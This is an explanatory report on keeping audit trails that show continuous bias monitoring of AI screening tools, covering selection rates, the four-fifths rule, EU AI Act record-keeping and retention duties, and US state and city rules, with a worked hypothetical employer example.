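# Audit trails for AI systems: the evidence that shows continuous bias monitoring

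## What an audit trail for bias monitoring contains and who reads it

Employers, lenders and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, grant credit and set the terms of policies. These systems can produce worse results for one group than for another, and a system that treated groups alike at launch may stop doing so when its software changes or different people start to apply. Bias monitoring means repeatedly measuring how a system's results differ between groups once it is in use. The groups that matter most in law share a protected characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

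An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system did, what changed, and who decided it. In bias monitoring, organisations keep one because an examiner might ask them to show that they monitored a system for bias all year. To do so, an organisation needs dated evidence that it measured bias at the intervals it had promised, on the system running at the time, and that someone dealt with the findings. A sound policy or a single good test result does not show that monitoring continued throughout the year.

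### Logs, documentation, audits and monitoring

Many organisations have plenty of material about an AI system but still cannot answer the examiner's questions, because their staff produced it for other purposes.

A log is a record that a system writes automatically as events happen. A screening tool's log might hold the time, score and outcome of each application. Developers also log their training runs, code and settings, mainly to help them reproduce and repair the software. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that such logs often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. In their invented example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was answering customers, which settings were active, who approved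 the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records technical events and human approvals in one sequence and is tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later alterations.

Documentation covers policies, model descriptions and similar texts that people revise from time to time, which Ojewale and colleagues call snapshots. A policy that promises a monthly review of hiring results is evidence that somebody designed a control, an auditor's term for a procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure. Showing that the control worked as designed throughout the period, which auditors call operating effectiveness, requires other evidence.

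A bias audit examines the system itself, usually at one date. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition of an AI audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. Many definitions also require independence, and Diakopoulos suggests calling a product team's examination of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. In New York City, the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains that an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has undergone a bias audit within one year of the use. An audit finished in January still meets this condition in November, but it is evidence only about the data the auditor examined, and the employer may have changed the tool since.

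Monitoring differs from auditing in who does the work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) divides responsibility for controlling an organisation's risks among three "lines". Operational managers own the risks and run the controls. Compliance and risk-management staff watch and challenge the managers. Internal auditors, who are independent of both groups, assess whether the arrangement works. The IIA's 2025 guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* assigns continuous monitoring to managers and compliance staff, and continuous auditing to internal auditors, who use technology to assess risks and controls on an ongoing basis and also test management's monitoring. In a company that uses software to screen applicants, the compliance department might compare results for men and women every month. The internal auditor would then check that the department had made these comparisons and used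 complete data.

One objection to continuous auditing, in GRC Report's *The Idea of Continuous Assurance*, is that checking every transaction finds only past mistakes, tests data when auditors should test controls, and is management's job anyway. This objection is persuasive for bias monitoring. The IIA accepts that auditors can audit continuously where management monitors nothing, but the organisation then has the auditor's figures and no monitoring of its own to show. The auditor is also poorly placed to judge monitoring they have done themselves.

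### What "continuous" commits an organisation to

"Continuous" can mean that software checks every decision as it happens, or that staff check on a fixed schedule. Both uses are common. The IIA's guide describes automated tests that flag individual transactions outside expected norms. Ojewale and colleagues treat monitoring after launch as recurring checks, and suggest that the record format for a high-risk system could require a check at a stated interval.

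A single decision has no selection rate, so one rejected applicant is consistent with both equal treatment and gross discrimination. A tool can log each decision immediately, but someone has to collect decisions over a week, month or quarter before comparing groups. Longer periods reduce random variation in the results, but a problem may then run for months before anyone sees it.

The organisation has to specify how often it records decisions, how often it compares groups and how many weeks of decisions each comparison covers, and it should do so before the monitoring period begins. If the policy requires monthly comparisons, an examiner will expect twelve results for the year and, if the file holds only nine, will ask about the other three. If the policy requires only "continuous monitoring", the examiner can't tell whether any results are missing.

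### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest comparison uses the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable result. If 80 people from one group apply and 20 advance, the group's selection rate is 25%. If 50 people from another group apply and 9 advance, the rate is 18%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For the second group, it is 18 ÷ 25, or 0.72.

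The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb for identifying adverse impact, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2009) describes as a substantially different rate of selection that works against members of a race, sex or ethnic group. The rule is part of the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which are included in the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Federal agencies "generally" regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a ratio above it as no such evidence, but the guidelines allow exceptions both ways. A smaller difference in selection rates can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant,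 or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of applicants. In the example above, one more successful applicant from the second group would raise its rate to 20% and the ratio to exactly 0.8. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

Under the guidelines, agencies usually look first at the overall hiring result for a job, then examine individual components, such as a screening tool, if that result shows adverse impact. A recorded selection rate is of little use unless the record identifies the stage of hiring it covers.

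The EEOC intends to withdraw these guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected final action on the interpretive parts for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Withdrawal would leave the statute in place, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. Separately from the guidelines, DCWP requires New York's bias audits to calculate the selection rate by sex and by race or ethnicity.

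### Why fairness measures can conflict

The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group. Other measures compare how accurate the tool is for each group, such as the share of qualified applicants it advances and the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. When the groups' rates of qualification differ, a tool usually cannot make all of these measures equal across groups.

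Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 25 in group B. A tool advances 40 qualified people from A, 20 qualified people from B and nobody else. It has found 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, but its selection rates are 40% and 20%, an impact ratio of 0.5. If the tool also advances 20 unqualified people from B, the impact ratio rises to 1, but half of the people it advances from B are then unqualified, compared with none from A.

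The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who are qualified, *t* the share of those qualified people whom the tool advances, *s* the group's selection rate and *v* the share of advanced people who are qualified. The proportion of the group who are both qualified and advanced can then be written in two ways:

*p* × *t* = *s* × *v*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must also have the higher *s*. Selection rates can then be equal only if the groups are equally qualified, unless the tool advances no qualified people.

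An organisation therefore has to choose a measure, and it should record its choice and reasons before it sees the results. Otherwise, an examiner may suspect that it picked whichever figure looked best. The impact ratio is easier to use because it needs only counts of applicants and selections. The accuracy measures depend on knowing who was qualified, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

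### Who reads the trail

A regulator wants to establish whether the organisation met its legal duties in a given period. Those duties vary by country and sector, but regulators often want the underlying counts as well as the organisation's conclusions. Missing records can also count against an employer, because the EEOC guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact if the employer has failed to keep the data and the group in question is under-represented in the job.

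An independent auditor tests a particular claim, for instance that the monthly reviews took place from January to December. The auditor's conclusions depend heavily on access. Diakopoulos treats the ability to feed a model inputs and observe its outputs as the minimum, and adds that an auditor may need access to more than one company. The organisation that uses an AI system (the deployer) often relies on the organisation that develops it or markets it under its own name (the provider). Internal auditors get access more easily. They want to know whether the controls worked and where the gaps are, early enough for management to fix them.

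Courts deal with particular people and dates. According to a National Law Review article, the plaintiff in a US disparate-impact case must first show that a specific selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Both sides may use the same audit trail. The article also advises employers to conduct their analyses under attorney-client privilege, which can shield them from disclosure. That is understandable as a defence against lawsuits, but an employer can hardly use an analysis it refuses to disclose as proof of bias monitoring.

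A rejected applicant wants to know whether a tool was used in the decision, which version was running, and whether a person reviewed the result. A monthly impact ratio doesn't show any of this, so the trail also has to include a record of each decision.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. Suppose a group's selection rate drops in the month after a software release. The release may have caused the drop, or a recruitment campaign in the same month may have changed who applied. The trail gives an investigator the dates of both the release and the campaign.

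### An example employer and the five kinds of record it needs

A hypothetical employer uses an AI tool to decide which applicants advance to the next stage of hiring. Each month 1,000 people apply: 500 men, 400 women and 100 who do not state their sex. The employer runs two versions of the tool in the first half of the year, and version 2 goes live on 1 April. A version is one exact combination of model, settings, prompts and thresholds in use during a known period.

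| Version | In use | Men applying each month | Men advanced each month | Women applying each month | Women advanced each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to March | 500 | 100 | 400 | 76 |
| 2 | April to June | 500 | 100 | 400 | 60 |

To show an examiner how it watched this tool, the employer needs five kinds of record:

- Decision records give the date and outcome of each application, and the version of the tool that handled it.
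- Change records cover every alteration to the model, settings, prompts or thresholds, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. They include any waiver, meaning permission to depart from a normal control.
- Group data link applicants to sex, race and other protected characteristics as far as the employer knows them. They also mark what is missing, such as the sex of 100 applicants a month.
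- Test results preserve each comparison between groups, with the counts behind it, the period, the measure and the name of whoever ran it. The employer keeps the unremarkable results too, because they are its evidence for the quiet months.
- Response records begin with an alert, a recorded event in which a monitoring result crosses a limit set beforehand. They continue with who looked into it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up they ordered.

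The examiner needs all five kinds of record and must be able to trace from one to another. Without the change records, the examiner can see from the decision records that version 2 replaced version 1, but not what the employer altered, why, or who approved it. Without the group data, nobody can recalculate the selection rates for June. If the employer has test results but no response records, it cannot prove that it did anything about a problem the results show it knew about.

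## Records required in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest record-keeping duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include tools that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, assess people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include car insurance or tools that detect financial fraud. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the Act with the changes marked.

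The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias before launch, and separately requires providers and deployers to monitor systems in use. No single article requires an organisation to keep measuring bias, so it has to read these duties together to work out what it must record.

### When the duties start

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit, insurance and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

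Article 111 also exempts some older systems. The duties apply to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If version 2 of the example employer's screening tool goes live on 1 April 2027, the employer could go on using it after December without keeping the records the Act prescribes, until the design changes significantly. An examiner would then need the employer's change records to establish whether the Act applies, but discrimination law covers the tool either way.

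### What the provider must have before launch

Article 10 covers the data sets that a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. The provider must examine them for biases that are likely to harm people's health or safety, affect their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider of a hiring tool might find that its training data contain few women who were hired as engineers. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate such biases. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, sets conditions for using sensitive personal data in this work. Article 10 does not require the provider to check which candidates the tool advances once an employer is using it.

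The written evidence goes into the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before the system reaches the market and keep up to date under Article 11. Annex IV lists the contents and gives the Act's most precise instructions about evidence of bias testing. The documentation must include metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, as well as test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also describe how accurate the system is for particular groups, why its performance metrics are appropriate, and what relevant changes it has made over the system's life. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the European Commission must draw up.

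Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of logging events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article sets minimum contents, including the start and end of each use. It has no such list for hiring, credit or insurance, so the provider of a screening tool has to decide whether to log the system version, score and outcome for each application. A log without the version and outcome would hardly serve its purpose, because nobody could use it to compare results before and after an update.

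Under Article 17 the provider must also run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for matters such as testing, record-keeping, modifications and staff responsibilities. The procedures must specify how often the provider tests. The Act lets the provider choose that frequency, so whether version 2 gets its own bias test depends largely on the schedule the provider has set.

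An employer can itself become a provider under Article 25, which transfers the provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. If the employer created version 2 by retraining the tool on its own past hires, it might have to produce all of this documentation. That would depend on whether the provider had foreseen the change in its original assessment and whether the change affected the tool's compliance or intended purpose.

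### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Articles 18, 19 and 26 set these minimum periods:

| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test reports | Provider | Until ten years after the system reaches the market | National authorities |
| Quality management documents | Provider | Until ten years after the system reaches the market | National authorities |
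| Automatic logs under the provider's control | Provider | Six months | An authority that makes a reasoned request |
| Automatic logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | Six months | Authorities, through the deployer's general duty to cooperate |

The ten-year period starts when the system reaches the market, regardless of when a document is written. A test report signed nine years after that date must be kept for only one more year, unless a later version counts as a new system. An employer must keep only the logs it controls. If it uses a tool over the internet, the logs may be stored on the provider's servers, and the employer then has none to keep unless its contract entitles it to a copy.

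Six months of logs is not enough for a yearly review. The example employer receives 12,000 applications a year, so if it deletes each log entry after six months, it holds about 6,000 at any time. By 1 October, it has deleted the last entry from version 1. A reviewer who starts the following January can recalculate selection rates only for July to December. Saved monthly results would still show that 76 women advanced in March and 60 in April, but the reviewer could not check either figure against the decisions.

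A discrimination claim can run into the same problem sooner. Suppose the tool rejects a woman on 10 June and she sues in November. The log of her application still exists, but the employer has deleted the version 1 logs that might show that women did better before the change. The employer could delete her entry too on 10 December, during the case. National rules on evidence may require the employer to preserve it, but neither Article 19 nor Article 26 extends the retention period when someone complains.

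The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, though not those of banks. Under Article 75c, it has five years to act after an infringement, or after the infringement ends if it is continuing. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the company may have lawfully deleted the logs before receiving such an order.

The employer can keep logs for longer, and may have to. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so an employer that has promised a yearly review has good grounds for keeping logs until the review is over. Data protection law may require earlier deletion, and if it does, it takes precedence over the Act. An employer should therefore record the period it chooses and why. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that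 financial services law requires.

### Monitoring a system in use

Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. Those instructions must describe performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If they don't mention comparing men with women, an employer could follow them without calculating any selection rates. The article also doesn't require the deployer to record what it finds. An employer that checks the figures every month but saves nothing has arguably complied, but can't prove that it did.

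A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, without undue delay. In the example, women's selection rate falls from 19% under version 1 to 15% under version 2 while men's stays at 20%, so the impact ratio drops from 0.95 to 0.75. These articles contain no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so the employer has to judge for itself whether the drop is reason enough to suspend use, and an authority may later question that judgement.

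If the system leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, that breach counts as a serious incident, and the deployer must inform the provider immediately. Under Article 73, the provider must then report the incident to the authority within 15 days of when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of it. An employer will find it hard to establish that date if it records when a test ran but not when somebody read the result.

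Article 27 also requires lenders, life and health insurers, public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess and record a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty does not apply to ordinary private employers. The assessment must include which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. The organisation must update the assessment when the facts change and notify the authority of the results.

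Article 72 sets out the provider's own monitoring duty. Throughout a system's life, the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance to check that it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The duty covers bias because Article 10 is one of those requirements. Article 10 concerns data sets, so a provider might argue that it needs to re-examine only those. But Annex IV also requires detailed information about how the provider monitors and controls the system, including foreseeable sources of discrimination, and this would be hard to supply without ever comparing results between groups.

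Providers also face a practical obstacle because usually only the employer knows who applied, who advanced and which applicants were women. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". A provider that wants monthly counts from its customers should require them in the contract.

The Act sets no interval for this monitoring and no retention period specifically for its results. Both depend on the provider's post-market monitoring plan, which Article 72 makes part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for hiring and credit tools. Providers can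 now fit the plan more freely to their product, but authorities will find omissions harder to spot without a common format.

### Who may see the records

Market surveillance authorities have the widest access. Article 74 entitles them to the provider's full documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where they need these for their work. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess the system's compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor.

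Article 77 covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that, under the Omnibus, these bodies now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary and pass them on without undue delay. Companies deal with one authority, but an equality body investigating a hiring tool depends on that authority to act promptly. If the documents do not establish whether an infringement took place, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

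If a rejection significantly affects an applicant, Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to have the employer explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone may also complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act gives applicants no right to inspect logs or bias tests, so an applicant who suspects a pattern of bias has to persuade an authority to investigate.

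### European standards and the bias profile

The Act describes most of these duties in general terms, and European standards supply the detail. The standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management. It applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that published EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, when the *Official Journal* published the Commission's decision. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard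 for public consultation* describes an earlier draft as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore has evidence that it established suitable procedures, but not that its hiring tool, for example, treats men and women alike.

Standards for bias and risk management are still drafts. The German standards institute DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November 2026 as the end of public consultation in Germany on prEN 18228, the risk management draft. The draft on bias is prEN 18283. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that it opened for public comment in October and would require each provider to draw up a "bias profile". The provider would proceed in three steps:

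1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the error tolerances before testing begins.

The profile would be part of the technical documentation, so the ten-year retention period would apply to it. If the provider dates the profile, an examiner can check that the provider set the tolerances before seeing the results.

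Under the draft, a provider must show that a system is acceptable, not presume so until someone finds a problem. This matters when numbers are small. Suppose a provider requires an impact ratio for women of at least 0.8. Version 1 of the example tool has a ratio of 0.95 each month, but a standard calculation that allows for a 5% risk of error shows that one month's figures are compatible with a true ratio as low as about 0.76. One month's figures are therefore not enough to show that the tool is acceptable, even though the provider has found no problem. With the figures for January to March combined, the lower limit rises to about 0.83 and the tool passes.

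Napolitano adds that the draft requires testing of a system's data and output but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. For a screening tool, the output might be a score and the outcome a job offer. Recruiters may override scores, or apply them more strictly to some candidates than to others. A provider could therefore meet every requirement in the draft without learning how many women its customers hired, which only the employers' own monitoring would show.

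### Who decides what counts as fair

Under the bias profile, the provider chooses the fairness measure. The official scope in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system. Their own specification therefore helps determine which differences count as a problem.

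Napolitano objects that this gives companies too much power. Most providers of hiring, credit, education and welfare systems also assess their own compliance, with no external audit before launch. Under Annex VI of the Act, they do this by checking their own quality management systems and technical documentation. The people affected have no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose, what biases it found or how much error it considered acceptable.

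Napolitano's example is Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France women made up 93% of those who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator ruled in 2025 that the system discriminated. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. The system may have worked well by that standard, and the disparity became known only through an outside investigation.

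The argument for letting providers choose the fairness measure is that such measures can conflict, so a single compulsory one would suit some uses badly. A lender learns which borrowers repay and can compare how reliable its approvals are for each group, whereas an employer often has only selection rates to compare. The draft would still make providers justify their choice before testing, and authorities could read the justification. Article 82 of the Act also allows an authority to demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights.

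These are good reasons to let providers choose, but not to hide the choice from applicants. Publishing the measure and the tolerance would reveal little about how the tool works and would let outsiders challenge a poor choice before it affected thousands of people. Until the law requires publication, an employer can ask for the bias profile when it buys the tool, because it needs to know the provider's measure for its own monitoring. If the provider tested whether the tool was equally accurate for men and women, and the employer tracks only selection rates, neither company can use its records to confirm the other's.

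## Records required in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so organisations' record-keeping duties come from city and state laws, federal anti-discrimination law and the rules of their own sector. Some of these laws require or reward testing the system for bias, some require organisations to keep particular records, and some require them to explain a decision to the person affected. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes the states as turning away from compulsory bias audits and towards disclosure. Because each disclosure concerns only one applicant, an employer could send every rejected woman an accurate explanation without noticing that its tool rejects women more often than men.

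### Tests in New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, is the clearest American requirement for a bias test. It covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions people reached on other grounds. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors therefore falls outside the law.

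The auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the provider. The audit gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must keep this summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

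Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching it, although discrimination law still applies. The fines, up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, are for a missing audit, summary or notice.

A yearly audit can also miss a change within the year. From January to June, the example employer advanced 600 of 3,000 men (20%) and 408 of 2,400 women (17%). An auditor who examined those six months together would calculate an impact ratio of 0.85, which is above four-fifths but averages 0.95 for version 1 and 0.75 for version 2. DCWP's rules do not expressly require the auditor to separate versions, or the employer to commission a new audit when the provider updates the tool.

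California's rules on automated employment decisions, issued by the Civil Rights Council under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, have been in force since October 2025. Under these rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence, although the rules do not require testing. Relevant evidence includes the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

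Continuous monitoring helps an employer more under these criteria than under New York's audit. By June, a January test of version 1 is no longer recent and doesn't cover the version in use. If an employer found a ratio of 0.75 in April and did nothing, that result could be used against it. The rules don't specify how much weight testing carries, so an employer can't know in advance whether a given testing programme will help its defence.

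California employers must also keep applications, personnel records and "automated-decision system data" for four years from the date of the record or the decision, whichever is later. The data include the tool's inputs and outputs, and anything used to customise it for the employer. Once an employer knows of a complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over. Under these rules, the example employer would still have to keep its records of version 1's decisions long after the AI Act's six-month minimum had ended.

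### Explanations owed to applicants

California also regulates automated decisions, under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses that already use automated decision tools must comply from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's new law takes effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's rules apply only to businesses the Act covers, and only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter knows how to interpret a tool's score, analyses it alongside other information and has authority to change the outcome, the tool falls outside the rules.

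A business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the tool, explain on request how the tool contributed to a decision, and usually let people opt out. In hiring, it can refuse the opt-out if the tool works for its stated purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer would find this hard to show without test results. The business must also write a risk assessment, update it within 45 days of a material change, and keep it for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. For tools already in use, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027.

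Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and they must give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The amendment does not prescribe a test or a retention period. People have two years to file a charge, so an employer that wants to defend its decisions should keep the evidence for at least that long.

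An older Illinois law on video interviews does require data about groups. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview must record the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invites, those it rejects and those it hires, and report the figures to the state every year. This is one of the few American laws that require employers to collect the data needed to calculate selection rates, but it is easy to avoid because it applies only when the employer relies solely on AI.

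Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 gives applicants more detail about their own cases. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that the bill, as it stood in May, would require an employer to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far the automated output contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person would be able to examine and correct data they had not supplied. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the enacted law's first duties took effect on 1 October 2026, including a duty to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved.

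### Colorado's change from assessments to notices

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment both every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. If the update to version 2 on 1 April had counted as substantial, the example employer would have had to complete a new assessment by 30 June.

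Businesses criticised the Colorado AI Act as complex and burdensome, and Governor Jared Polis asked for changes even as he signed it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Davis Polk, lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the elements the new law omits.

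The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in employment, lending, insurance, housing and several other fields. A deployer must keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after each decision. These "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. The wording is firmer for developers, the law's term for companies that build or sell these tools, whose records "include" version identifiers, changelogs and the notices of updates they sent to customers. Developers must keep each record for three years after creating it.

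Developers must tell deployers about material updates "within a reasonable time", which can be after release. Version 2 might therefore be screening applicants before the example employer learns of it, unless the employer's contract requires earlier notice.

Most of the deployer's work is giving notices. Employers must disclose that they use the tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the decision and the tool's role in it. They must also explain how the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. On request, they must give the tool's name, its developer and any version number. From April to June, the example employer rejects 400 men, 340 women and some applicants of unstated sex each month, so it would have to send at least 740 adverse-decision notices a month. If it rejected a woman on 10 June 2027, it would have to notify her by 10 July and keep the records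 until at least 10 June 2030.

The statute's closest provision to bias monitoring requires developers to give deployers instructions for monitoring the tool. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the first draft of the rules under the statute, suggested that these instructions cover collecting and analysing aggregate data "as appropriate". The draft did not specify which data to collect or how often to analyse them, and it did not call for comparisons between groups.

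Version records may matter more in a discrimination lawsuit than in an inspection. The new law creates no private right to sue, but it leaves existing discrimination law in place and directs courts to apportion fault between developer and deployer. It also voids most contract terms that would make one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination. If the selection rate for women falls after an update, both companies will need to establish who changed what. The developer might blame the employer's choice of threshold, and the employer could answer only if it had recorded its settings.

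### When Colorado presumes that a tool mattered

The law applies only if a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law firm Seyfarth called the meaning of this phrase the most important unresolved issue in the August draft, which offered two standards for it. A revised draft of 6 October chose one and presumed material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the final decision. The employer could rebut the presumption with contemporaneous evidence, such as proof that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information.

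The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but as of 3 December they were not yet final, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, a score, rank or recommendation about a person is presumed to have had a material influence if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut this, the employer can offer evidence about the person who decided:

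- They independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority and the subject knowledge to reach their own view.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the tool's output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

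Few employers that screen many applications could produce such evidence. If recruiters at the example employer spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 applications a month, they would need 250 hours, too many for one full-time recruiter, and they would also have to record what they looked at. Accepting that the law applies and sending the notices would probably be cheaper.

The presumption determines whether the law covers a tool. It doesn't determine whether anyone discriminated, since a manager who reviews every file carefully may still favour men. But the evidence can also help the employer find out whether a disparity comes from the tool or from the people using it. If the employer records each score next to the human decision, it can compare how often recruiters overrule the tool for men and for women.

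### Objections and the xAI lawsuit

Business groups objected to the presumption before the rules were adopted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who agreed with an accurate tool on independent grounds would still trigger the presumption. This is a fair criticism of the "consistent with the outcome" test. But it makes sense for the employer to carry the burden of proof, because only the employer can know how its reviewer reached a decision.

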